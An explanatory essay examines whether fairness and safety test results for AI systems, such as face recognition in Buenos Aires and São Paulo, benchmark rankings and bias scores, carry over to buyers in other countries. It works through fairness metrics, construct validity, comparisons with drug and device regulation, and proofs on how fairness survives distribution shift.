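# Whether an AI system's fairness can be inherited from a benchmark or vendor, and the limits of Western-built safety tests in the Global South

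## What fairness tests measure, and who relies on them

A fairness test checks whether an AI system treats groups of people differently, for example by making more mistakes about women than about men, or by removing one language community's posts more often than another's. The developer, a university or a public laboratory usually runs the test on whatever people and languages it has data for. Governments and companies in Africa, Asia and Latin America buy many AI systems from firms elsewhere, and they have to decide how well test results from other places apply to their own residents or customers. The same question arises for safety tests, which look for harmful behaviour.

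Buenos Aires began scanning its streets for fugitives with face recognition software in April 2019. According to La Nación's *¿Es inconstitucional el reconocimiento facial porteño?*, the city had bought the software from a Russian company and could run it on 300 of its 7,000 cameras. The trade site Biometric Update reported in *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition* that a local firm, Danaide, won the contract six minutes after the tender and installed the system. A judge later tried and failed to find out who had supplied the matching algorithm, although Biometric Update had named NtechLab as the supplier in 2020.

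Several organisations sued, partly on the ground that such software makes more errors on women and on people with dark skin. According to the appeal judgment, Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC, *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino* (2023), the city blamed wrongful stops on bad entries in the national register of wanted persons. The city also said it could not explain how the software recognised people, because it held only a licence and the developer did not disclose the source code. ODIA, the digital rights group that had brought the case, called the city's position a fallacy, arguing that a government cannot assert that a system works without discrimination if it has not seen the code and does not know how the developer trained it. The judges found that the plaintiffs had not substantiated their claim of bias, but also that it was unknown whether the software was biased, since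 some technical information had never come out. They barred any restart until the oversight bodies had tested the software for unequal impact. Brodersen (2025) reported in *Reconocimiento facial* that at the end of 2025 the system was still suspended while similar ones spread in the provinces.

In São Paulo, a similar gap in the evidence led to the opposite outcome. A city councillor's lawsuit over the risk of discrimination had halted the tender for Smart Sampa, now Latin America's largest face recognition system. An appeal judge let the tender go ahead because she saw no evidence that video monitoring would reinforce discrimination, according to the local paper J1 Diário. The city's own tender papers acknowledged a high probability of bias, as Biometric Update noted in *$1.9M a month bid wins contract for Sao Paulo 20k-camera biometric surveillance*. The municipal security secretary has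 since said that the system "has no prejudice", according to an AFP story in the Taipei Times (2026).

### How a test result reaches a buyer

The vendor is the company that builds or sells a system, and the deployer is the body that uses it on real people. In Buenos Aires the city was the deployer, and the vendor's side seems to have been two firms, only one of which the city dealt with openly. A deployer can also become a vendor. Prodam, São Paulo's municipal IT company, has drawn up a plan, the *Plano de Negócio Preliminar da Oportunidade*, to work with a private partner to offer other Brazilian towns a platform modelled on Smart Sampa. The plan cites São Paulo's arrest figures as proof of success and allows for a client trial of up to 90 days. A town that signed up would probably be at least two steps removed from whoever had tested the face matcher.

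Much of that testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. In face recognition, the items are photographs, and the score measures how often the software wrongly matches two different people or fails to match two photographs of the same person. Because the set is fixed, people can compare scores across years and companies. But a fixed set includes only certain faces under certain lighting.

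Buyers rarely see the full results of a test, and may see only a ranking. When Domingues (2019) presented the Japanese company NEC to Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, one slide read "NIST #1" for iris, fingerprint, face and voice recognition. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the best-known tests of face recognition algorithms. Two years earlier, the announcement of an NEC system for 400 street cameras in the country of Georgia had also cited a NIST result, as Biometric Update reported in *NEC facial recognition solution implemented in cities across Georgia*. A first-place ranking reflects accuracy over a whole test set, so an algorithm can rank first and still make more errors for some groups than for others. The campaign site Privacy SOS quoted a NIST technologist as saying that the agency had found demographic differences in most of the algorithms it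 studied.

A developer can also report a score in a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and how it did on tests. Or the score can appear in the purchase documents, as a requirement in the tender or a certificate attached to the contract. Biometric Update's *5 commonsense steps for mayors wanting biometric surveillance* advised cities to negotiate over error rates, continuing tests and "bias certification", and said that most municipal negotiations are mainly about cost. In Latin America, purchase documents may contain little detail. Caeiro (2022), in *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America*, studied the Buenos Aires system and a 2020 pilot in São Paulo and found obscure procurement and no proper human rights assessment.

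### Three meanings of "fair"

Even when a certificate of fairness reaches the buyer, its meaning depends on what the tester counted. In a hypothetical example, a camera system checks 10,000 people from each of two groups against a list of wanted persons.

| | On the list, flagged | On the list, missed | Not on the list, flagged | Not on the list, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 180 | 20 | 98 | 9,702 |
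| Group B | 90 | 10 | 99 | 9,801 |

The true positive rate is the share of people on the list whom the system flags. It is 90 percent in both group A (180 out of 200) and group B (90 out of 100). The false positive rate is the share of people not on the list whom the system flags. It is 1 percent in both group A (98 out of 9,800) and group B (99 out of 9,900). A system satisfies *equalised odds* when each of these rates is the same for every group, as it is here.

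*Demographic parity* requires the system to flag every group at the same rate. The system fails this test because it flags 2.8 percent of group A (278 people) and 1.9 percent of group B (189 people). *Predictive parity* requires flags to be correct equally often for every group. About 65 percent of flags are correct in group A (180 of 278) and about 48 percent in group B (90 of 189), so it fails this test too. A police officer who stops a flagged member of group B is therefore more likely than not to have the wrong person, even though the system's error rates are the same for both groups.

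The cause is the difference in base rates, the share of each group that really is on the list (2 percent in A, 1 percent in B). When base rates differ, these measures generally conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a version of this for risk scores in 2016, and Chouldechova proved one for yes-or-no decisions in 2017. If a tester certifies a system as "fair" without naming the measure, the buyer has to guess which kind of inequality the tester ruled out.

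Cities often publish yet another kind of figure. In the Buenos Aires case, one of the plaintiffs, the human rights organisation CELS, cited an official count of 1,648 people whom the system had helped bring before the courts and 141 "false positives", people whom police had detained although there was no warrant against them. That is roughly one wrongful detention for every twelve justified ones. This ratio resembles the quantity behind predictive parity, except that police had checked the alerts first. A false positive rate would instead divide the false alarms by the number of people not on the list who walked past a camera. That rate would be tiny, and a vendor could truthfully quote it for the same system that produced 141 wrongful detentions.

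Such counts also combine the software's errors with human errors. In Smart Sampa's first year, more than 8 percent of the people police arrested as fugitives had to be released because of errors, according to an AFP analysis published in the Taipei Times. At least 59 were victims of mistaken identity, and at least 141 arrests were based on outdated warrants. Only the mistaken identities are relevant to how well the software compares faces, which is all a face recognition benchmark covers.

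These numbers can't be reliably broken down by race, because official data omit the race of more than half of those jailed after Smart Sampa caught them. Amarilis Costa, a lawyer who co-wrote a critical report on the programme, told AFP that this gap makes it impossible to know whether the system discriminates. The research centre CESeC looked at 151 arrests made through face recognition in Brazil in 2019 and found that about 90 percent of the people arrested were black, Biometric Update reported. CESeC also asked for data on false matches but received none. Without that data, the 90 percent could reflect software that errs more on black faces, a wanted list made up mostly of black people, or the placement of the cameras. A vendor's test can detect only the first of these, though all three may be equally serious for the person arrested.

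### What a threshold does

All of these rates depend on a threshold that somebody has to choose. Face recognition software compares two images, gives them a similarity score, and declares a match if the score is above the threshold. With a higher threshold, the police stop fewer innocent people but miss more wanted ones. Content filters similarly score how harmful a post seems and remove it if the score is above a threshold.

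Officials do not always describe matching thresholds and error rates well. The Buenos Aires government told the court that its facial recognition system had no error threshold because it identified biometric data, not likenesses. But in the same submission it said the software searched for similarities across 562 points of the face, which requires a cut-off for what counts as a match. The city also reported no false positives since it adjusted the configuration in September 2019. The first-instance judge noted that later reports from the ombudsman and the national criminal records registry did not support this claim.

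São Paulo announced a minimum match of 90 percent for its facial recognition cameras, which Agência Brasil's *São Paulo to have facial recognition cameras* (2023) reported as part of a protocol to ensure accuracy. This threshold is a point on the software's own scale, not a 90 percent chance that a match is correct, and only testing can show what error rate it corresponds to.

A single threshold can produce different error rates in different groups. If the software tends to give two strangers from one region higher similarity scores than two strangers from another, people from the higher-scoring region will suffer more false alarms at every threshold where the scores diverge. A benchmark's error rates apply only to the threshold the tester used, so a deployer who picks another threshold has no test result for the system as it runs.

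### Where fairness and safety tests meet

Safety tests look for harm, regardless of who suffers it. A tester might check whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon, or whether a filter stops threats before they reach their target. The result is usually one score for the whole test set, which can hide poor performance on part of it. For example, if a filter catches 95 percent of threats in English but only 60 percent in Amharic, and 19 of every 20 test items are in English and the rest in Amharic, its overall score would still be about 93 percent.

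This is a safety failure for Amharic speakers, since two in five threats get through. It is also unfair, because English speakers using the same product are better protected. In the terms of the table above, the filter has different true positive rates for the two languages. It might also delete harmless Amharic posts more often than harmless English ones, which would be a gap in false positive rates. So a safety test is in effect also a fairness test if it reports results by language or group, since a total alone doesn't show whether the filter works equally well for everyone.

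### "Global South" and "Western-centric"

Policy papers usually place these buyers in the "Global South". The United Nations trade body uses the term for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Same Stereotypes, Different Term*, trace it to the American activist Carl Oglesby, who used it in a 1969 essay against the Vietnam War. It became prominent in the 1980s, after the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line between rich and poor countries by income per head. Some scholars now use it for marginalised people anywhere, including those in rich countries.

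A test is "Western-centric" if its languages, faces, list of groups or idea of harm come mainly from the United States and Western Europe. This doesn't depend on the vendor's nationality. The software in Buenos Aires reportedly came from Russia, and NEC is Japanese, but NEC showed the deputies in Brasília an American ranking.

Radiya-Dixit and Christin object to the term "Global South" because it treats very different countries as one and is often shorthand for being behind in AI. Their policy brief, *Moving Beyond the Term “Global South” in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025), draws on interviews with 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics, many of whom felt pressure to use the term anyway because American funders and readers recognise it. One interviewee, a South African at a government research organisation, complained that China and South Africa both operate under the banner of the Global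 South but mean different things by it. Interviews with 20 English speakers cannot establish how widespread these connotations are, but the objection to grouping such different countries together does not depend on the sample. It matters to anyone who buys AI systems, because a buyer in Lima has no more reason to rely on an error rate measured in Lagos than on one measured in London. The brief advises naming the specific region, country or community, which seems right for test results, since people within one country can differ in language and appearance as much as people from different countries.

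The term does describe something many of these buyers share, which is that their test results come from elsewhere. Buyers who act on those results without testing again accept what can be called the *inheritance claim*, that a system found fair on a benchmark or by its vendor can be taken to be fair where it is deployed.

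## The argument that a fairness result can be relied on elsewhere

The full argument for the inheritance claim has four premises. In them, T stands for whatever test the system took.

1. The system scored as fair on test T.
2. T measures fairness.
3. What T measured stays the same when the system moves to a new place.
4. Nothing outside T affects how fair the system is in use.

Therefore, the system is fair in the new place.

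The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt one of the four premises. If a premise is false, the test result gives no good reason to think the system is fair in the new place, though it may still be fair there. The Buenos Aires judges took roughly this position when they found the claim of bias unsubstantiated but still barred a restart without further tests. Premise 4 is too strong as it stands, since something outside a test nearly always makes some difference. A more charitable reading is that nothing outside T makes enough difference to change the verdict.

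When a buyer relies on a vendor, premise 1 becomes "the vendor says that the system scored as fair on a test". The vendor may be mistaken, or may have picked the most flattering of several tests. The other three premises are all about T, so a buyer who doesn't know what T was can't check any of them either. Unless the contract obliges the vendor to disclose the test, the buyer is taking the whole argument on trust.

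### Who holds the claim

Few people would state the argument outright, but international policy includes claims close to its conclusion. On 6 July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the opening of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that "safety travels with the technology" when countries align on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. He also called for common baselines and evaluation methods, according to the official text, United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026) reports that he had made the commercial case in New Delhi in February, saying that shared benchmarks would allow a start-up there to expand worldwide with confidence.

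Guterres was proposing what countries should do about safety, not vouching for existing test results or addressing fairness in particular. Even if every country adopted the same test, a system could pass it in one country and fail it in another, so agreeing on a method doesn't establish premise 3. Other leaders have put more weight on testing at home. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted all countries to be able to build and use AI and to test it on their own terms.

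Liz Orembo, a researcher at Research ICT Africa who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, objects that the Geneva remark assumes countries already agree on what safety is (*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, 2026). She distinguishes model risks, such as a model's ability to deceive people or help build weapons, from deployment risks, which arise between a system, the institution using it and the people it affects. Her examples of the latter include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. She argues that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and the same model can still cause harm elsewhere, because the relationships around it have changed.

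Her examples count against different premises. She cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" in languages that developers neglect. This counts against premise 3, because a test in those languages would have caught the error, and the remedy is a broader test. A welfare office that hears no appeals counts against premise 4, because no test of the software would reveal the problem, however many languages it covered, and only the office can fix it. Orembo's article is an opinion piece with brief examples, so it doesn't establish how common either problem is.

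### Whether the test measures fairness

A tester can measure a person's height directly, but has to infer fairness from something countable, such as error rates. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, examine this inference with tools from the social sciences. They call fairness a construct, an abstraction that nobody can observe directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct the tester claims it captures. They insist that validity is always a matter of degree and that the tester has to argue for it.

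One of their examples is software that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but had it predict future costs instead. Black patients had less access to care than white patients with similar needs, so their past costs were lower. Obermeyer and colleagues, who analysed one such system, found that only 18 percent of the patients it picked were Black, and that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. A fairness test that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong.

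Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, two of which seem especially useful to a buyer. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. It can mislead because measures that share a flaw, such as crime-risk scores that count arrests as crimes, will agree with one another. A second certificate of fairness therefore adds little if both testers used the same kind of data. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts relevant facts that were not part of the measurement. For a bias test, the relevant fact would be bias in the product that people actually use.

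Jacobs and Wallach also call fairness "essentially contested", since people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. A test can capture at most one of these ideas, such as equalised odds, but testers often claim more. The position paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticises the habit of treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of general ability. The same criticism applies when a vendor tests how a model handles English pronouns and reports the result as a score for "bias".

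The problem has not gone away: *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) still describes construct validity as having had limited attention in AI evaluation practice.

### An experiment on bias tests

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether standard bias tests predict bias in realistic use. They examined how seven language models (three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM) link occupations to genders.

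The researchers adapted the standard tests from existing benchmarks. In one, the model reads about a physician who hired a secretary because "he" or "she" was overwhelmed with clients, and has to say whom the pronoun refers to. In another, the model continues a fragment such as "accountant is", and the tester compares the probabilities of male and female words. For the realistic tests, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, profiles of imaginary users for product designers, and short exercises for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per task for each of 40 occupations, and the researchers counted pronouns to classify each text as about a man or a woman.

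For an occupation, let *m* be the share of texts about men and *f* the share about women. The study used three measures, each of which is zero for an unbiased model:

- Skew is the average of *m* − *f* over all occupations.
- Neutrality is the average of |*m* − *f*|, the size of the gap regardless of direction.
- Stereotype is the average share of texts that match the occupation's majority gender, minus the share that go against it.

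The skew and neutrality scores can disagree sharply. If a model made every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, and followed stereotypes this way for equal numbers of female and male occupations, its skew would be a perfect 0 but its neutrality score would be 1, the worst possible.

Among the Llama models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three standard scores, so a buyer might reasonably have chosen it. But it was the least biased in only two of nine realistic comparisons, which applied three measures to each of three writing tasks. Picking one of the three models at random would have been right in three of the nine on average. The pattern for Google's models was similar. Results on the realistic tasks also agreed little with one another, so even a good result on bedtime stories was a poor guide to the user profiles. The results differed from task to task even though the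 language and the models were the same.

This is a small study of models that are several generations old. It covers one kind of bias, treats gender as binary, and uses prompts the researchers wrote themselves. With two successes in nine, we can't tell a weak relationship from none. But a buyer who relies on a bias score needs evidence that it predicts bias in the intended use, and Lum and colleagues looked for such evidence and didn't find it.

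### What lies outside the test

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) defines the *portability trap* as a failure to understand that a system designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Selbst and colleagues argue that programmers learn to prize code that works anywhere, and that machine learning encourages this habit because one method can predict loan defaults, reoffending or job performance. But the setting determines which errors matter. An employer who screens applications by software may not mind letting through some weak candidates, because an interview follows, whereas a false positive in a criminal court can keep someone in jail. They add that systems may not transfer well even between two court districts. They think techniques for adapting a model to new data are of limited help, because these treat a new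 setting as only a change in the statistics.

They describe a related mistake, the *framing trap*, which is to assess a system without considering the people who act on its output. Their example is software that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. The vendor may guarantee that the recommendations treat racial groups alike, but judges don't always follow them. Suppose the software recommends release for 60 percent of defendants in each of two groups, and judges release nobody against its advice. If they follow every recommendation to release in group A but reject a quarter of those in group B, they release 60 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B. A test of the software alone would still find exact demographic parity.

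Institutions can also limit or magnify the damage from an error. Orembo observes that proposals for AI safety often assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, and a press able to expose failures. Two cities might run the same face recognition system with the same error rates. In one, someone the police stop by mistake shows an identity card and leaves after ten minutes, while in the other that person spends the weekend in a cell.

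Selbst and colleagues go further and say it is a category error to call a tool fair apart from its social setting, because fairness is a property of systems such as employment or criminal justice. This seems too strong for a buyer. If face recognition software wrongly matches one group ten times as often as another, fair policing will be difficult whatever the officers do, and a test can detect that difference. A good test result is useful because it can rule out one source of unfairness, but premise 4 requires that there be no other important sources.

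Safety benchmarks also leave out a good deal. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 percent test only for known risks that the designers defined in advance, 79 percent mainly report the share of items passed or failed, and 68 percent use single exchanges instead of longer conversations. About a third specify which risks they cover. Only five fell into the category that includes well-documented machine learning problems such as shifts in the data and uneven harm to vulnerable groups, which an importing country would most want to know about. The counts come from manual coding, and Yu and colleagues treat them as indicating trends.

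Yu and colleagues also show how a score can stay the same while people's exposure to harm changes. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are. One older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 95.1 percent of hateful or toxic requests in a benchmark, and such requests made up about 0.14 percent of queries in a collection of real chatbot conversations. That gives about 7 unrefused requests in every 100,000 queries. If hateful requests were ten times as common in another country, perhaps before a tense election, the figure would be about 70, with no change in the model or its score. They conclude that current benchmarks are an inadequate basis for claiming that a system is safe in deployment, and this applies in the vendor's home market as much as abroad.

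Some people who build these benchmarks seem to agree. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Those who worked in industry said they evaluated deployed systems using user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), rather than published benchmarks. Only one of the five regularly updated his own benchmark, and several didn't know whether anyone used theirs. One worried that benchmarks could give model developers a false sense of safety, and said that the stereotypes people recognise in a Western context may differ from those elsewhere. Five people, mostly from the researchers' own professional networks, can't represent the field. But if their account is typical, a foreign buyer may be relying on a published score that the vendor's own staff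 would consider insufficient, without seeing the internal evidence those staff use.

### When test results do carry over

People nevertheless rely on tests from other countries, usually with good reason. An electric kettle that passed its safety tests in Germany will be about as safe in Kenya, where the mains voltage is nearly the same. Under the international CB scheme, a manufacturer can use one laboratory's report to seek approval in more than 50 countries, adding tests only where a country has declared a relevant difference. Poorer countries gain the most from such arrangements because they can least afford to repeat the tests. If they refused every foreign result, they would often have to go without the product or use it untested.

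Electrical ratings can be relied on elsewhere because the tests measure the danger fairly directly, for example by checking how much current leaks through the casing. Engineers also know which outside conditions matter, and manufacturers print the main ones, voltage and frequency, on the label. The buyer only has to compare the label with the local supply.

Equipment with this kind of rating may still not do its job. Selbst and colleagues recount the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for a development project in West Africa. The equipment failed because the designers assumed different socket standards and hadn't considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity. So even electrical goods support premise 3 better than premise 4.

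Medicines are a closer comparison, because people's bodies and circumstances differ in ways that can change a trial's result. In 1998 the regulators of the European Union, the United States and Japan agreed on a guideline for accepting each other's trials, and it is still in effect as EMA's *ICH E5 (R1) Ethnic factors in the acceptability of foreign clinical data*. Its "ethnic factors" include diet and medical practice as well as genes and body size. According to Pharma Focus Asia's *The Role of ICH-E5*, the regulator first checks that the foreign data are complete, then considers how sensitive the medicine is to ethnic factors, and then decides whether that sensitivity calls for a bridging study. Hsiao, Tsou and colleagues explain that this is a supplementary study in the new region that allows the regulator to extrapolate the foreign results to the people there.

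The guideline is meant to avoid unnecessary repeat trials, so a regulator may accept a medicine without a new study. A medicine is more likely to need a bridging study if the gap between a useful dose and a harmful one is narrow, or if the body breaks it down mainly through one enzyme that varies between populations. The regulator may also approve a different dose. Studies found that Asian patients had about twice as much of the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin in their blood as white patients did, and the American label advises a lower starting dose for Asian patients.

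The pulse oximeter shows what can happen when nobody takes this step. The device estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining red and infrared light through a finger and measuring how much of each is absorbed. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and manufacturers calibrate the device on healthy volunteers. In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood in American hospitals. At one hospital, when the oximeter showed an acceptable 92 to 96 percent, the true level was below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of readings for Black patients and 3.6 percent for white patients. Doctors had published evidence of the problem as early as 1990, but American guidance from 2013 still accepted tests on as few as ten people, two of them with dark skin.

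The oximeter failed these patients in the same country where it was tested, so the country of testing was not the problem. Its makers, like the kettle's, measured the right thing and on average measured it well. But skin colour affected the reading, few of the people in the tests had dark skin, and the reported accuracy was an average over everyone. The error was also hard to notice in use. A faulty kettle may trip a fuse, but a wrong oxygen reading looks like any other unless someone sends blood to a laboratory. Errors by a content filter or a credit-scoring system are similarly hard to notice, especially for the people who run it.

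These cases support a weaker, conditional form of the inheritance claim. A buyer may presume that a system is fair in a new place, in the sense that T measured and for the groups that T covered, if:

1. the buyer can see what T was and how the system scored for each group, not only on average;
2. there is evidence that scores on T predict the harm in question in the use the buyer intends;
3. the conditions known to change the score are the same in the new place, or a smaller local test, like a bridging study, shows that the differences don't matter;
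4. the buyer has separately checked how staff will act on the output and what happens to people when it is wrong.

This presumption lasts only until local evidence contradicts it, so somebody has to look for that evidence. The third condition is probably the hardest to meet. Pharmacologists can often tell from a medicine's chemistry whether it is likely to act differently in another population. Developers of language models have no equally reliable way to predict which differences between places will matter, so buyers of AI will often need a local test where a drug regulator could do without one.

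## When a fairness result survives a change of population

Premise 3 of the argument for inheritance was that whatever the test measured stays the same when the system moves to a new place. Whether this is true depends on how the new place differs from the old one. *Distribution shift* is the statistical term for a difference between the population a system was tested on and the population it is used on. For several kinds of shift, proofs establish which fairness measures carry over, but each proof assumes something about the new place that only evidence from there can confirm.

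### Four kinds of shift

Suppose a bank buys software that flags loan applicants likely to default. The vendor tested it in another country and found it fair to women and men. The bank's applicants could differ from the people in the test in four ways.

- *Group sizes.* More of the applicants are women, but the women resemble the women in the test and the men resemble the men.
- *Base rates.* Women default less often than they did in the test, but those who default have the same sort of file as before, and so do those who repay. This is *label shift*, also known as prior probability shift.
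- *Inputs.* More applicants have irregular incomes, but a person with a given file is exactly as likely to default as in the test. This is *covariate shift*, "covariate" being a statistician's word for an input.
- *The relation between inputs and outcomes.* Where the vendor ran the test, an irregular income was a sign of trouble. In the new country most people are self-employed, and those with irregular incomes repay as reliably as anyone else.

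If only one of these things changes, and the bank keeps the vendor's software and threshold, the three fairness measures behave as follows.

| What changes | What stays the same | Equalised odds | Demographic parity | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | Inputs and outcomes within each group | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over |
| Base rates | Inputs, among people of the same group and outcome | Carries over | Can fail | Can fail |
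| Inputs | Outcomes, among people of the same group with the same inputs | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Relation of inputs to outcomes | Inputs within each group | Can fail | Carries over | Can fail |

Much of the table follows from two conditions that Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) set out in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. The demographic parity gap stays the same if each group's inputs have the same distribution in both places. The equalised odds gap stays the same if the inputs for each combination of group and outcome have the same distribution in both places.

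Covariate shift breaks both conditions. If the software's false alarms fall mostly on people with irregular incomes, and more of the women now have such incomes, the software flags more of the women who would have repaid. Even a model that gives each person the right probability of default before and after the shift doesn't preserve predictive parity. The bank flags everyone above a threshold, and the share of those people who default depends on how many are far above it and how many are just above it.

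The last row of the table shows that a fairness measure can carry over even when many of the software's flags are now wrong. The software uses only the inputs, so if those haven't changed, it will flag the same share of women and of men as it did in the test, and demographic parity will survive.

### Why equalised odds survives a change in group sizes

An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, prove the case in which only the proportions of the groups change. They measure unfairness as the average of two gaps between groups:

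Δodds = ½ ( |TPR of A − TPR of B| + |FPR of A − FPR of B| )

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The proposition is that if Δodds is zero in the test population, and the new population differs only in the share of people in each group, then Δodds is zero there too. The proof has four steps.

1. The same underlying process produces the data in both places. Given a person's group, outcome and other characteristics, the inputs have the same distribution in each.
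2. Since only the group shares have changed, the inputs of people in group A with a positive outcome have the same distribution in both places. This is also true of the other three combinations of group and outcome.
3. The software is a fixed function of its inputs, so it flags the same proportion of people in each of the four combinations as before.
4. Δodds depends on those four proportions and nothing else, so it has the same value in both places.

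These steps don't require the value to be zero, so a gap of five points would also carry over exactly. An and colleagues add that the result holds when the share of each outcome changes. Their proof assumes that all the underlying factors are independent of one another, which, taken literally, would rule out groups with different base rates. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) shows that this assumption is unnecessary by proving that equalised odds carries over whenever the second step is true, even if group sizes change and base rates change by different amounts in different groups at the same time.

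Factors other than group and outcome, such as lighting or the make of camera, can also affect the inputs. Suppose a face recognition system has no gap between groups by day but a gap of 20 points at night. If nine-tenths of the test photographs are taken by day, the tester will measure a gap of 2 points. A city that uses the system on photographs taken mostly at night, in the same nine-to-one ratio, will have a gap of 18 points. An and colleagues prove that equalised odds survives such a change if the system satisfied it at every value of the factor, which here means both by day and at night. A single fairness score for the whole test can't show whether the system meets that condition.

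The proof also doesn't cover values of the factor that were missing from the test, such as a camera the tester never tried. An and colleagues call this *domain shift* and found it much harder to deal with. In one experiment, they trained software to classify faces by gender on UTKFace, a collection of photographs, then ran it on FairFace, a collection from different sources, and compared error rates by race. With ordinary training, Δodds was 4.8 points on UTKFace and 9.9 on FairFace. With a standard method of fairness training, it was 2.4 points on UTKFace and 9.8 on FairFace. The fairness training therefore halved the gap on the collection used for training but barely changed it on the new one. The researchers' own method reduced the gap on FairFace to 5.7 points, but it had to learn from unlabelled FairFace photographs, and the researchers used some labelled ones to choose the best version.

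### A worked example with different base rates

When base rates change, simple arithmetic gives the effect on the other two measures. Let *b* be a group's base rate. Asiaee and Aryan use these formulas:

share of the group flagged = *b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR

share of flags that are correct = (*b* × TPR) ÷ (share of the group flagged)

Suppose that in the vendor's test 30 percent of applicants in both groups would default. The software catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It satisfies all three measures of fairness. In the new country, group A is the same as in the test, but only 10 percent of group B would default. The table shows what happens to 1,000 applicants from one group, first if the software's error rates for B stay the same, and then if its false positive rate for B rises to 25 percent.

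| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either group in the test; group A in the new country | 240 | 70 | 31% | 77% |
| Group B in the new country, same error rates | 80 | 90 | 17% | 47% |
| Group B in the new country, false positive rate of 25% | 80 | 225 | 30.5% | 26% |

In the second row, equalised odds still holds exactly, as the proof shows it must. But the bank now flags 17 percent of group B and 31 percent of group A, and more than half of the flags on group B are wrong. A vendor would have kept a promise of equalised odds but broken a promise of predictive parity.

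The third row is worse for group B than the second in every way that matters to an applicant. The software wrongly flags two and a half times as many people, perhaps because it treats the irregular incomes of reliable borrowers as a bad sign. Yet the bank flags 30.5 percent of B and 31 percent of A, so demographic parity looks almost perfect. A regulator who monitored only these shares would conclude that the problem in the second row had gone away. This mistake is probably tempting, because it is harder to learn which flagged applicants would have repaid than to collect the shares.

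We should expect demographic parity to fail when base rates change. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a system better than chance can satisfy demographic parity under two sets of base rates only if the groups' base rates change in one exact ratio to each other. With the error rates in the first two rows, that ratio is one to one, so the 20-point fall in B's base rate would have preserved parity only if A's had also fallen by 20 points. They prove a similar result for predictive parity, where the condition is even less likely to hold by accident.

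A simulation confirms the formulas. As base rates moved apart, the equalised odds gap stayed at about 0.03 while the demographic parity gap grew from almost nothing to over 0.2. But the simulation kept the distribution of inputs fixed for each combination of group and outcome, so it can't show how often that holds when a real system moves to a new population.

The proposed remedy is to estimate the new base rates from local records without outcomes, then set a separate threshold for each group. In simulation, about 500 such records per group were enough to bring the demographic parity gap below 0.05. In the main comparison, that gap fell from 0.106 to 0.020, but the equalised odds gap rose from 0.03 to 0.15. A deployer who corrects demographic parity locally may therefore lose the equalised odds that had carried over without correction.

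### A limit on how much fairness can be lost

Often a buyer knows that the new population is different but not exactly how. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, ask how unfair the system could become if the difference is no larger than some limit. Their general result is an inequality:

Δ(π, new) ≤ Δ(π, test) + **L** · **B**

- π is the policy, which means the software together with its thresholds.
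- Δ is the disparity, the amount of unfairness on whichever measure the user has chosen. It is zero for a perfectly fair system.
- "Test" and "new" are the two populations.
- **B** is a list with one number for each group. Each number is an upper limit on how far that group's inputs and outcomes in the new place differ from those in the test. The user also chooses the yardstick for this distance.
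- **L** is another list with one number for each group. Each number is the fastest rate at which the worst possible disparity can grow as that group's shift gets larger.
- The dot means that one multiplies each group's number in **L** by its number in **B** and adds up the results.

The reasoning is like calculating the greatest height a walker could have reached from the starting height, the steepest slope on the route and the distance walked. Chen and colleagues consider the worst disparity in any population within the limits **B**. When the limits are zero, this is the disparity in the test. If the worst disparity can't rise faster than **L** as the limits widen, it can't have risen by more than **L** · **B** in total.

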